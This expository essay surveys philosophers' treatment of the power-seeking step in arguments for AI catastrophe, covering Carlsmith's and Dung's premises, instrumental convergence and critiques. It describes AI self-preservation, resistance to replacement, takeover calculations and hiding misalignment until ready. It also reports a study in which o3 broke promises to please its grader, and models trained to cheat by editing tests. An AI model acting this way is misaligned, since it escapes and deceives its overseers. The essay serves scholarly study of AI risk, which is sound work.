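# How analytic philosophers treat the power-seeking step in arguments for AI catastrophe

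## The argument for AI catastrophe and its power-seeking step

Arguments for AI catastrophe are meant to show that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. The arguments examined here concern AI systems that act as agents, pursue goals their designers did not want them to have, and take power from humans because power helps them reach those goals. Other worries about AI, such as fatal accidents with self-driving cars or criminals who might use it to design weapons, fall outside these arguments.

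The argument for AI catastrophe depends heavily on the power-seeking step. This step is the inference from the supposition that engineers build very capable AI systems, some of them with the wrong goals, to the further claim that some of these systems will try to gain power over humans on a dangerous scale.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Philosophers often work from a version of the argument by Joseph Carlsmith, who set it out in a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and later cut the report down to a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the chapter's six premises and gives each a label. By 2070, on this argument:

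1. Possibility: it will be feasible, technically and financially, to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant way.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: "Some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways."
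5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth premise is the power-seeking step. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of the ability to determine its own future, and extinction is one form of it. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

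"Powerful and agentic in the relevant way" is shorthand for three properties described in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* First, the systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Second, they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Third, that model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. The power-seeking step relies mainly on the second and third properties, because a system will seek power as a means to its objectives only if it makes plans and understands what power could do for it.

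In the report each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is a product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

Here P(4 | 1–3) is the probability of the fourth premise given that the first three are true. Carlsmith estimated the product at about 5% when he made the report public in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls these numbers subjective and highly unstable. But because the probabilities are multiplied, anyone who halves the probability of the fourth premise and leaves the other estimates alone also halves the estimated risk of catastrophe by this route.

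### Final goals, instrumental goals and two theses about them

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with some other goal. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Such a system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search through possible proofs. It therefore has a reason to seek money even if nobody designed it to value money for its own sake.

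The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual general statement of this point. His instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), says that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a "wide range" of final goals and circumstances. Bostrom adds that this implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Thorstad argues that the values can be useful in this way even if it isn't true that many agents are likely to pursue them.

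If the theorem-proving system has a goal that extends into the future, then in many scenarios it can do more for that goal if it is still running. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. Bostrom concludes that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, such agents would care about survival instrumentally and "to some degree". He also thinks that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from alteration, since a future self with other goals would stop working towards the present ones. But he lists exceptions, such as that an agent might change its own goals to become a partner that others can trust. Bales and colleagues point out that money and influence are less helpful to an agent whose goal is to do nothing, which is why the thesis covers a "wide variety" of final goals but not all of them.

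Power is a convergent goal almost by definition. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith uses the word, roughly, for whatever is useful in a given environment to many kinds of agents with many kinds of objectives. This definition leaves open whether an AI system would seek power, how much it would seek, and whether it would take power from people who object.

The other background thesis, also Bostrom's, is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could be superb at all of these and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is meant to counter the reassuring thought that a system clever enough to threaten humanity would also be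 clever enough to see that its goal was silly or wicked.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that this only works for a thin notion of intelligence. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon hold that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals and modify them, and that a system able to do so would seek rational and ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues doubt that such reflection is necessary, because many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without it. Their reply seems fair as far as it goes. It shows that general intelligence and dangerous goals can coexist in humans, so anyone who expects machines to be different needs to explain why.

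The orthogonality thesis, however, is only a claim about logical possibility, as Bostrom states in a footnote. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a system any goal they liked. It also does not establish which goals are likely, so the possibility of a superintelligence that counts grains of sand is no evidence that a company will build one.

### Why misalignment is not enough

Dung counts an AI system as misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its designers want it to pursue. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, while Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. These definitions are all meant to separate having the wrong aim from being bad at the job. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*,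 a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith compares an employee who lacks competence and gives a poor presentation with a competent one who has the wrong objective and steals from the firm in some ingenious way.

Misalignment in this sense can be trivial. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. This system is misaligned because its goals are not quite the ones people would want it to have, but it is hard to see why anyone should worry about it. An argument that moves from misalignment to an attempt to take power therefore needs a further premise, either about how far the system's goals diverge from human ones or about what even small divergences lead a capable planner to do.

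In the talk, Carlsmith also hypothesizes that, for systems with the strategic abilities he has in mind, misaligned behaviour in a situation strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking in that situation too. His reason is that misaligned behaviour serves a problematic objective, and power is useful for most objectives. He acknowledges that much of this is open to question. The green tea case suggests one possible objection. More power would let the system promote more tea, but a system that also cares a great deal about human freedom may have far stronger reasons to leave people alone. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs much more severe misalignment than the definitions require.

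In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues that power-seeking matters so much because the harm from other failures is limited. A system that does not try to gain or keep power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. He compares such a failure to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a reactor is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or evade the clean-up crew. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with more skill than they have. This is a good reason to think that a catastrophe would come about through power-seeking, but it gives no reason to think that misaligned systems will seek power.

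The report also gives a longer wording of the premises, in which Alignment Difficulty is already about power. The premise is that it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build attractive systems that would. Power-Seeking then adds that people will deploy some systems of the second kind, that these will meet the inputs that trigger power-seeking, and that the resulting damage will exceed a trillion dollars. Much of the inference from bad goals to power-seeking is therefore made in Alignment Difficulty, and a critic who attacks only Power-Seeking, the fourth premise, can leave it unaddressed. Thorstad recognizes this and notes that the leading arguments for both premises appeal to instrumental convergence.

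### Three readings of the step

People who disagree about the power-seeking step sometimes have different claims in mind. The step can be read as a necessary truth about rational agents, a statistical claim about possible goals, or a contingent prediction about the systems people will actually build. Evidence that is decisive for one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

The power-seeking step can be read as the claim that, necessarily, any sufficiently rational and capable agent with misaligned goals seeks power over humans. Support for this claim would have to come from the theory of rational choice alone, by deriving power-seeking from what it is to have goals and pursue them well. No experiment could establish it, and a single coherent counterexample would refute it. Counterexamples are easy to find. An agent might want to do nothing, or its only misaligned goal might be one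 it can fully achieve quickly with what it already has. The orthogonality thesis also counts against this reading, because if nearly any final goal can accompany high intelligence, so can a firm final commitment to leaving humans in charge. Bostrom's claim is weaker, as his phrases "wide range" and "many intelligent agents" show.

On a statistical reading, the counterexamples are real but rare, and most of the final goals an agent could have would give it reason to seek power. The natural support for this claim is mathematical, but there are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no meaning until someone specifies how to weight them, and a result may depend on the weighting chosen. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about "most" reward functions, which are rules that score the outcomes an agent can bring about. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what happens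 when an agent's desires are sampled at random from the space of all possible desires. We can learn a great deal about the space of goals from such work, but it applies to next decade's AI systems only if training picks out goals in a way that resembles the random draw, or at least does not steer towards the exceptions.

Read literally, Carlsmith's fourth premise is a prediction, with a date, about systems that people have actually deployed. The relevant evidence is how developers train AI systems, which goals that training tends to produce, what customers and governments will pay for, and how existing systems behave when they have a chance to gain power. Bales and colleagues insist on this reading when they write that what matters is future systems' actual goals, which may or may not be typical. On this reading, the step depends on facts that philosophers cannot settle from first principles.

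The statistical claim is neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction. Power-seeking might serve nearly every possible goal but not the unusual ones that developers manage to instil. Or it might serve only a minority of possible goals, but commercial training might favour that minority because customers want systems that complete long, difficult projects. Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. If companies deploy a great many, a small fraction would make the premise true, provided that they did enough damage.

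### How the argument reached the philosophy journals

The central idea predates current AI technology. In two 2008 papers, Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably show certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, called these papers pioneering but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of inner urge humans feel. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies but not something people have a drive to do. His 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines* presented the two theses together, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the case at length. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, then turned this material into premises and assigned probabilities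 to them. He posted the report as a preprint in June 2022, so later authors date it to either 2021 or 2022. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong and the empirical evidence at that time as weak.

From 2023 on, many academic philosophers took up the argument. Bales and D'Alessandro, at Oxford, and Kirk-Giannini, at Rutgers University–Newark, wrote their survey for *Philosophy Compass*. David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, became the most persistent critic of the power-seeking step. He first criticized the mathematical results, in Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and two years later he also criticized informal arguments. He singles out three sources for the argument from misalignment to catastrophic power-seeking: Carlsmith's report, a paper by Ngo and Bales, and one by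 Dung, who argued in 2024 that a misaligned AI able to take power will try to. Christian Tarsney, who works on decision theory, takes an intermediate position. In Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he suspects that the claim may have limited use for prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

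## Dung's argument that a misaligned AI able to take power will try to

Carlsmith put a probability on catastrophe. Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends a flat prediction, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The paper appeared online in 2024, ahead of its issue of the journal *AI & Society*. Dung thought that most warnings about extreme risk came without an explicit argument, which left critics with nothing definite to criticise, so he offered them five premises:

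1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build misaligned AI with the same capability.
4. If someone builds misaligned AI with this capability, some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
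5. If such an AI tries by 2100, humanity will permanently lose its power by 2100.

Each premise supplies the "if" clause of the next, and the last premise leads to the conclusion. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Dung supports premise 1 mainly by noting that large language models had kept gaining abilities as developers increased their size, data and computing power. He doesn't think a takeover requires superintelligence, which he defines as AI vastly superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Superiority in a few fields such as hacking or military strategy might be enough, especially since the computers that trained such a system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. For premise 2, he points to commercial and military incentives. He also argues that algorithms leak and computing power gets cheaper, so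 many groups will eventually be able to build what only one can at first.

Dung bases premise 3 on the difficulty of specifying what humans want and of making a system pursue it in situations unlike its training. In a 2023 paper, he argued that existing systems already show misalignment. If many groups build powerful AI, only one of them has to get this wrong. However, part of his case for premise 3 depends on premise 4. He says misalignment in advanced systems will be hard to detect because a system that aims to disempower humanity has a reason to act aligned until it is ready. Someone who doubts that misaligned systems would have this aim should give this point less weight.

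### What "capable" means

Dung uses "capable of disempowering humanity" to describe an AI that would succeed if it tried. He gives the example of chess, where Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him because Carlsen would win if he tried, even though he might choose to lose. A weaker use of "capable" would require only a non-negligible chance of success, but Dung rejects it because he wants a conclusion about what will happen.

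With this definition, premise 5 follows almost entirely from the meaning of its words. It leaves open only the timing, since an AI could begin its attempt in 2099 and finish in 2101. Dung finds this implausible and adds that it would hardly affect the argument's significance.

Whether humanity could defend itself is still a hard question, but it now belongs to premise 1. People might notice the attempt and cut the power, or use other AI systems to fight back, but a system they could stop in this way isn't capable in Dung's sense. Readers can easily overlook this when they assign probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity could build AI with a serious chance of taking over, but also thinks that such an AI would fail half the time. If she enters 0.8 for premise 1 and 1 for premise 5, she leaves out all the cases in which the AI fails.

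The argument therefore needs premise 4 to get from misalignment to an attempt to take power. Dung says this premise fills a crucial gap, because an AI can be misaligned in as many ways as there are goals for it to have. His broad definition of misalignment makes premise 3 easier to accept but premise 4 harder, since some of the systems premise 4 covers may have goals that are only slightly off. The strong sense of "capable" makes premise 4 easier to accept, because it limits the premise to systems that would succeed if they tried to take power, and these have less reason than weaker systems to hold back for fear of failure.

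### From useful to attempted

The case for premise 4 begins with the instrumental convergence thesis. Dung imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe. Like the theorem-proving system, it has a reason to gain resources and keep running. Humans might switch it off, so it would benefit from controlling them. Dung holds that the same reasoning applies to almost every other misaligned goal.

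That goes further than the thesis, which covers only a wide range of goals. Dung also moves quickly from power to disempowerment, writing that if power-seeking is a convergent instrumental goal, then so is disempowering humanity. But a system can gain a good deal of power by earning money or renting more computers, and for many goals it may have no use for more. Thorstad therefore asks for a stronger premise, that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

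Dung illustrates his reasoning with gorillas. Humans have no final desire for there to be fewer gorillas, but they harmed them by taking their habitat for living space and putting them in zoos to show to children. Zoos fit premise 4 fairly well because people lock up gorillas deliberately, but habitat loss doesn't, because people can clear a forest without trying to disempower the gorillas in it. If AI harmed humanity as a side effect in this way, the catastrophe would happen even if premise 4 were false.

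Even if disempowering humanity would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI will attempt it. To close this gap, Dung assumes that the AI is a powerful optimizer, a system that does whatever best serves its final goals. He says that an optimizer will try to achieve an instrumental goal if:

1. it believes that it can achieve the goal;
2. it believes that achieving the goal would be useful;
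3. the expected costs of pursuing the goal are relatively low.

The system measures both usefulness and cost by its own final goals. (Readers who dislike talk of AI beliefs can, he says, substitute "representations".)

Dung gives no formula, but his conditions fit into one. Let V be the value to the system of the future after a successful takeover, F the value after a failed one, and B the value of the best it can do without trying. V and F already take into account whatever the attempt costs. If the system gives success a probability of p, an optimizer tries when:

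p × V + (1 − p) × F > B

Suppose a system can get 90 units of what it wants by cooperating with people, 100 by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. It will attempt a takeover that has a 95% chance of success, which is worth 95 units in expectation, but not one that has an 85% chance, which is worth 85. Both attempts have positive expected value, so positive expected value isn't enough to make an optimizer act. If the system instead has a goal that can use almost unlimited resources, so that a takeover is worth 1,000 units, it will try even with a 10% chance of success, because the attempt is then worth 100 units.

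By definition, a system that optimizes for its final goals will try to take power if it recognizes that trying is its best option. The rest of Dung's argument depends on empirical assumptions, including that developers will build optimizers at all.

Dung infers the first two conditions from the system's intelligence. An AI capable of disempowering humanity would be very smart, so it should know that it can do so and that doing so would be useful. This is plausible but not guaranteed. An AI is capable in Dung's sense if it would succeed if it tried, and it might not have the evidence to know this, for example because its developers restrict what it can find out about its surroundings.

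The third condition seems to me to be the weakest of the three as he defends it.

The only downside of a takeover that Dung counts is that it uses resources the system could have put toward its goal, such as making paperclips. This is right for the paperclip maximizer, since humans don't figure in its goal. But if a system's goals also include human freedom, as in the variation on the green tea case, the takeover itself is a downside, and greater skill doesn't reduce it. In a footnote, Dung says he thinks the same reasoning applies to misaligned complex goals and sets of goals, but he doesn't argue for this.

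### Why humans mostly refrain

Dung considers one objection to premise 4. Money, allies and status help people with most of their aims too, yet hardly anyone tries to subjugate the rest of humanity. So instrumental convergence doesn't seem to imply power-seeking on that scale.

He replies that no human can disempower humanity, and that some probably would try if they could. This is a good point. Nobody has ever been in the position that premise 4 describes, so human restraint is weak evidence about what an agent in that position would do. Fear of failure and punishment must also account for much of that restraint, but not all of it. A nurse on a night shift could steal from sleeping patients at very little risk, and most nurses don't, because they care about their patients or about being honest.

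Dung accepts that some humans would not try to take power even if they could succeed. He says these people are "aligned" with the rest of humanity because its wellbeing is one of their final goals. They are not a counterexample to Premise 4, since it is only about misaligned AI.

But "aligned" now has a looser meaning than in Dung's definition, which depends on what an AI's designers want. A system could be misaligned by that definition and still have human wellbeing among its final goals, much as a person can be ambitious, unreliable and fairly kind. If caring about others is enough to stop such a person from taking over the world, it should also be enough to stop many misaligned AI systems. Premise 4 can still hold, because it requires only one system that doesn't care about others, but the claim that virtually every misaligned goal leads to an attempted takeover is much harder to defend.

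Dung takes a deeper version of the objection more seriously. People have many drives and dispositions, some of which compete, and it is often unclear where their final goals end and their instrumental goals begin. Any of these drives might put someone off seeking domination. Dung notes, for example, that some people just don't like being the centre of attention. He concedes that if AI motivation turns out to be similarly messy, one can't cleanly infer that AIs will seek power on a massive scale.

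But he has reservations. If AI minds are messy, he says, their goals become practically impossible to predict, and only a small fraction of the logically possible goals involve human wellbeing. The point about prediction also weakens his own case, because if we can't predict an AI's goals, we can't predict that it will want to take over. The point about logically possible goals has the same problem as the statistical reading of the step, which is that training need not resemble a random draw. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward answers that people approve of. This process is far from random, though it may well fail to produce the goals they intend.

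Dung also suggests that instrumental convergence, which does occur in humans, might outweigh an AI's other dispositions, but he gives no reason to think this likely. Finally, he replies that AI minds may not be messy, because current training methods seem to separate final goals strictly from instrumental ones. He admits significant uncertainty about this, and some chance that AI systems will acquire tendencies that limit their power-seeking.

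### Whether reward becomes the goal

Dung has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what the system does and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Dung, the system learns to optimize the reward function as well as possible, so this function seems to determine its final goal. Anything else it learns to seek during training would then be instrumental. If he is right, a standard way of training AI tends to produce the strict optimizers that his three conditions require.

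A common reply is that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. A warehouse robot might earn a point whenever it puts a parcel on the right shelf. The training algorithm uses the points to strengthen whatever processes in the robot led to them. If those processes had to do with parcels and shelves, the robot gets better at shelving parcels. Nothing in the procedure requires it to represent the points, let alone want them. It might end up with the final goal of having parcels on shelves, or with a bundle of habits and no clear final goal. If these possibilities lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same score, so the training algorithm can't distinguish them. Evolution is a rough parallel, since it selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their overriding aim.

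This reply shows that we can't infer a system's final goal from its reward function, but it leaves open the possibility that some systems will pursue reward. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have representations of reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. The researchers studied saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model was trying to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, or to do what its developers intended. These two aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the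 researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if trained on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if trained on those in which it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

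Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

So reinforcement learning can make a system more responsive to what it thinks will earn reward, as one would expect on Dung's view. The evidence for a strict division between final and instrumental goals is much weaker. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which can vary with context. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means, for example to avoid modification, which is the distinction Dung needs. Their trend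 comes from a single training run, and they mostly used short programming tasks.

Another of their results suggests that reward alone doesn't determine what a system cares about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught both to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, this kind of training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another company's model. The comparison is imperfect because the invented documents were about OpenAI, but similar training seems to have left the two models with very different dispositions.

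Even a system that adopted its reward function as its final goal could have stranger goals than Dung's picture suggests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. A shopkeeper who wants a thriving business might reward a system for the cash in the till, and the system might come to value cash as an end. It would still have both final and instrumental goals, but cash would be one of its final goals, whereas the shopkeeper wants cash only as a means. This could strengthen the case for premise 4, since a system that values resources for their own sake needs no further reason to acquire them.

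A reward-seeker's incentive to take power also depends on what kind of reward it wants. If it wants high scores far into the future, it would benefit from controlling the process that assigns them, and the people who run that process are an obstacle. If it only wants a high score on the present task, it can often get one by cheating on a test, so it would have little reason to take over the world.

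### One system, and people who build it on purpose

Like Carlsmith's fourth premise, premise 4 can be true even if almost all misaligned systems never try to take power. If developers build twenty misaligned systems capable of taking power, and each has an independent 5% chance of trying, the probability that at least one tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

But real systems are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and data and often run many copies of the same model. If all twenty systems were certain to behave alike, the probability would fall back to 5%. Having many powerful systems also makes it harder for any one of them to be capable in Dung's sense, because the others might stop it.

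Dung adds a second way a takeover attempt could happen, which doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. If many groups, perhaps even small groups of ordinary citizens, can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, some may deliberately direct it to try. They might do this as an act of terrorism, for fun because they underestimate the danger, or in the hope of ruling everyone else.

This is a reasonable worry if the technology spreads as widely as he expects. But strictly speaking, it doesn't support premise 4, because by Dung's definition an AI that attacks humanity as its designers intend is aligned. The second route leads to the conclusion through misuse rather than misalignment. Dung gives it as the main reason his argument yields only a lower bound on the probability of disempowerment.

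### Putting numbers on the premises

Dung invites readers to interpret the argument probabilistically and form their own estimates. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative.

| Stage | Probability, given the stages before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity becomes capable of building the AI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
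| Someone builds it | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Someone builds a misaligned one | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| A misaligned one tries to disempower humanity | 0.5 | 0.324 |
| It succeeds by 2100 | 1 | 0.324 |

The result is about 0.32. A reader who accepts Dung's other numbers but lowers the fourth to 0.1 gets about 0.06, roughly a fifth of the risk.

Dividing any of the other premises' probabilities by five would have the same effect on the total, but premise 4 deserves the attention because the arguments for it leave room for such different estimates. Someone who expects strict optimizers with no concern for people might put it close to 1, which would bring the total close to 0.65, while someone who expects messy systems with some concern for people might put it well below 0.1.

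As with Carlsmith's product, the multiplication works only with conditional probabilities, so the fourth number supposes that someone has already built a misaligned and capable AI. But logicians often read "if A, then B" as a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. On that reading, premise 4 is automatically true in any future in which nobody builds such an AI. Its probability is:

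P(if A, then B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B | A))

Here A is the claim that someone builds misaligned AI with the required capability, and B is the claim that such an AI tries to disempower humanity. If P(A) is 0.648 and P(B | A) is 0.1, the material conditional has a probability of about 0.42. If P(A) is only 0.1, its probability rises to 0.91, although the chance that such an AI would try is still one in ten. A person could call premise 4 very probable just because she doubts that anyone will build the AI.

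The error grows when someone multiplies these figures. If the fourth conditional probability is 0.1, premises 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.92, about 0.93 and about 0.42 as material conditionals. Multiplying these by 0.8 for premise 1 and 1 for premise 5 gives about 0.28, more than four times the correct answer. The joint probability of the premises is still about 0.06 on this reading, so Dung's lower bound is sound. The multiplication is wrong because it treats the premises as independent, when a later premise can be true simply because an earlier step has failed.

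A reader can also make the opposite mistake and use the overall probability that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. Thorstad's restatement of Carlsmith's premises could lead to this mistake, because it drops the conditions Carlsmith attached to them. In the example, the overall probability is about 0.06. Using it as the fourth number counts the doubts about the first three premises twice and gives a result of about 0.04.

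## Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini on the goals future AI will actually have

Carlsmith and Dung wrote down premises and defended them. Bales and colleagues were surveying the debate for other philosophers, and they organise the case for worry around four questions instead:

1. Why might AI systems seek power?
2. Why might they succeed in getting it?
3. Why might that lead to catastrophe?
4. Why would anyone build and deploy such systems?

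Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini list questions in their survey, which commits them to less than a list of premises would. The answers cannot be multiplied together to get a probability, and the survey does not offer one. They tell readers to treat the arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They conclude that it is unsettled whether advanced AI is likely to seek power, a far weaker verdict than the one Dung published in the same year.

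They answer the last three questions briefly. AI systems might gain power because they are much better than people at the relevant tasks, because there are many copies of them, or because people hand it over, as an army might do with its drones. Their power could be catastrophic if they competed with humans for resources or disempowered humans to prevent interference. People might deploy such systems anyway because they don't believe in the danger, because they are racing a competitor, or because a system seemed safe until it was in use.

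Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini begin their answer to the first question with the instrumental convergence thesis, listing survival, resources and self-improvement as instrumental goals. A system clever enough to see that these would help with its final goal might adopt them as subgoals, and pursuing them is a way of seeking power. In a footnote, they add that people might deliberately give an AI system power-seeking goals, in which case the thesis isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

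This reasoning could fail if a particular subgoal doesn't belong on the list, if the goals AI systems end up with are among the exceptions to the thesis, or if the systems don't have goals at all.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Bales and colleagues point out that the supposedly convergent subgoals are varied, so some may be convergent even if others aren't. J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, accepts some and rejects others, while the legal scholar Peter Salib disputes only self-improvement.

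The usual case for self-improvement is that a more capable system does better at almost any goal, so a system that could make itself more capable would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that an AI thinking about a smarter version of itself is in much the same position as humans thinking about AI smarter than they are. The new version might not share its goals, and might get rid of it. (He allows that words like "fear" and "want" may be metaphors here. He only needs the AI to act as if they applied.)

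Salib calls the original system AI1 and its improved successor AI2. Suppose AI1's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that AI1 itself makes. If it gives AI2 a copy of this goal, AI2 will try to maximise the number that AI2 makes, and AI1 will have built a stronger competitor for metal.

AI1 could try to avoid this by training AI2 on the same reward function it was trained on. But a reward function doesn't settle what a system comes to value, as the warehouse robot example showed. Perhaps AI1 was rewarded for making paperclips and came to care about bending metal. AI2 might then discover during training that casting paperclips is faster, and come to care about casting. It would earn more reward than AI1 did, but by AI1's values it would be a disaster, because it would use up metal without bending it. AI1 also can't just copy its real goal into AI2, because that goal is spread across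 billions of parameters, and human researchers haven't solved the problem of finding it there either.

Other methods are less risky. AI1 could make exact copies of itself, though copies with self-regarding goals would compete with one another. It could also run on faster hardware, which Salib considers a fairly safe but limited form of improvement.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on whether it can improve itself, recognise the risk in doing so, and align its successor. A system that doesn't see the risk will go ahead, and so will one that already knows how to align its successor. Salib expects AI to become able to recognise the risk first, to improve itself second, and to solve alignment last. He argues that noticing the alignment problem is easier than solving it, and that a system able to do advanced machine learning research would already understand enough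 to notice it. So he predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

Salib makes a good case that self-improvement isn't automatically attractive to an AI, but how attractive it is depends on what the AI could achieve without it. Suppose AI1 can achieve 50 units of what it wants without improving itself, while a successor would achieve 100 if it had the same goal and none if it had a different one. AI1 does better by improving itself only if it has more than a 50% chance of passing on its goal. But if its developers plan to replace it next month, when it will have achieved only 5 units, it needs only more than a 5% chance.

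Salib's argument is also less reassuring about power-seeking than about self-improvement. If AI1 has reason to fear a more capable successor, it has the same reason when its developers are building the successor, so it has a motive to stop them. Salib argues that AI systems which individually disfavoured self-improvement might cooperate to resist it. He also assumes the rest of the instrumental convergence thesis, since AI2 is dangerous to AI1 largely because AI2 would seek resources and protect itself. Anyone who rejects the whole thesis therefore can't use much of his argument.

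### Typical goals and actual goals

Power might help with nearly every possible goal but not with the goals that future AI systems actually have. The statistical reading of the step would then be true, but the prediction that these systems will seek power could still be false. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make this their main criticism of the case for power-seeking, developing a point that Goertzel (2015) made in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a response to Bostrom's book. As they describe Goertzel's point, safety will depend on the specific goals that future systems develop, and human intentions, technical limits and the materials and methods of training will probably constrain these goals.

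Bales and colleagues make the same point about the orthogonality thesis. Even if high intelligence is compatible with most goals, the thesis would be irrelevant if the goals that future systems actually have turned out to be exceptions.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on this. The probability that power over humans would help a system with its goal is

P(power helps) = Σ P(g) × h(g)

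where the sum runs over all the possible goals g, P(g) is the probability that training produces the goal g, and h(g) is 1 if power would help with that goal and 0 if it wouldn't. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and power helps with 990 of them. If training picks a goal at random, the probability is 99%. If training produces one of the ten exceptions 70% of the time, the probability is only 30%. It can also go the other way. Power might help with just 100 of the 1,000 goals, but if training produces one of those 100 goals 70% of the time, the probability is 70% and not 10%.

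The instrumental convergence thesis concerns which goals would lead an AI to seek power. It does not cover how likely future AI systems are to have those goals, which depends on how companies train them. The survey's criticism therefore makes the power-seeking step an empirical claim.

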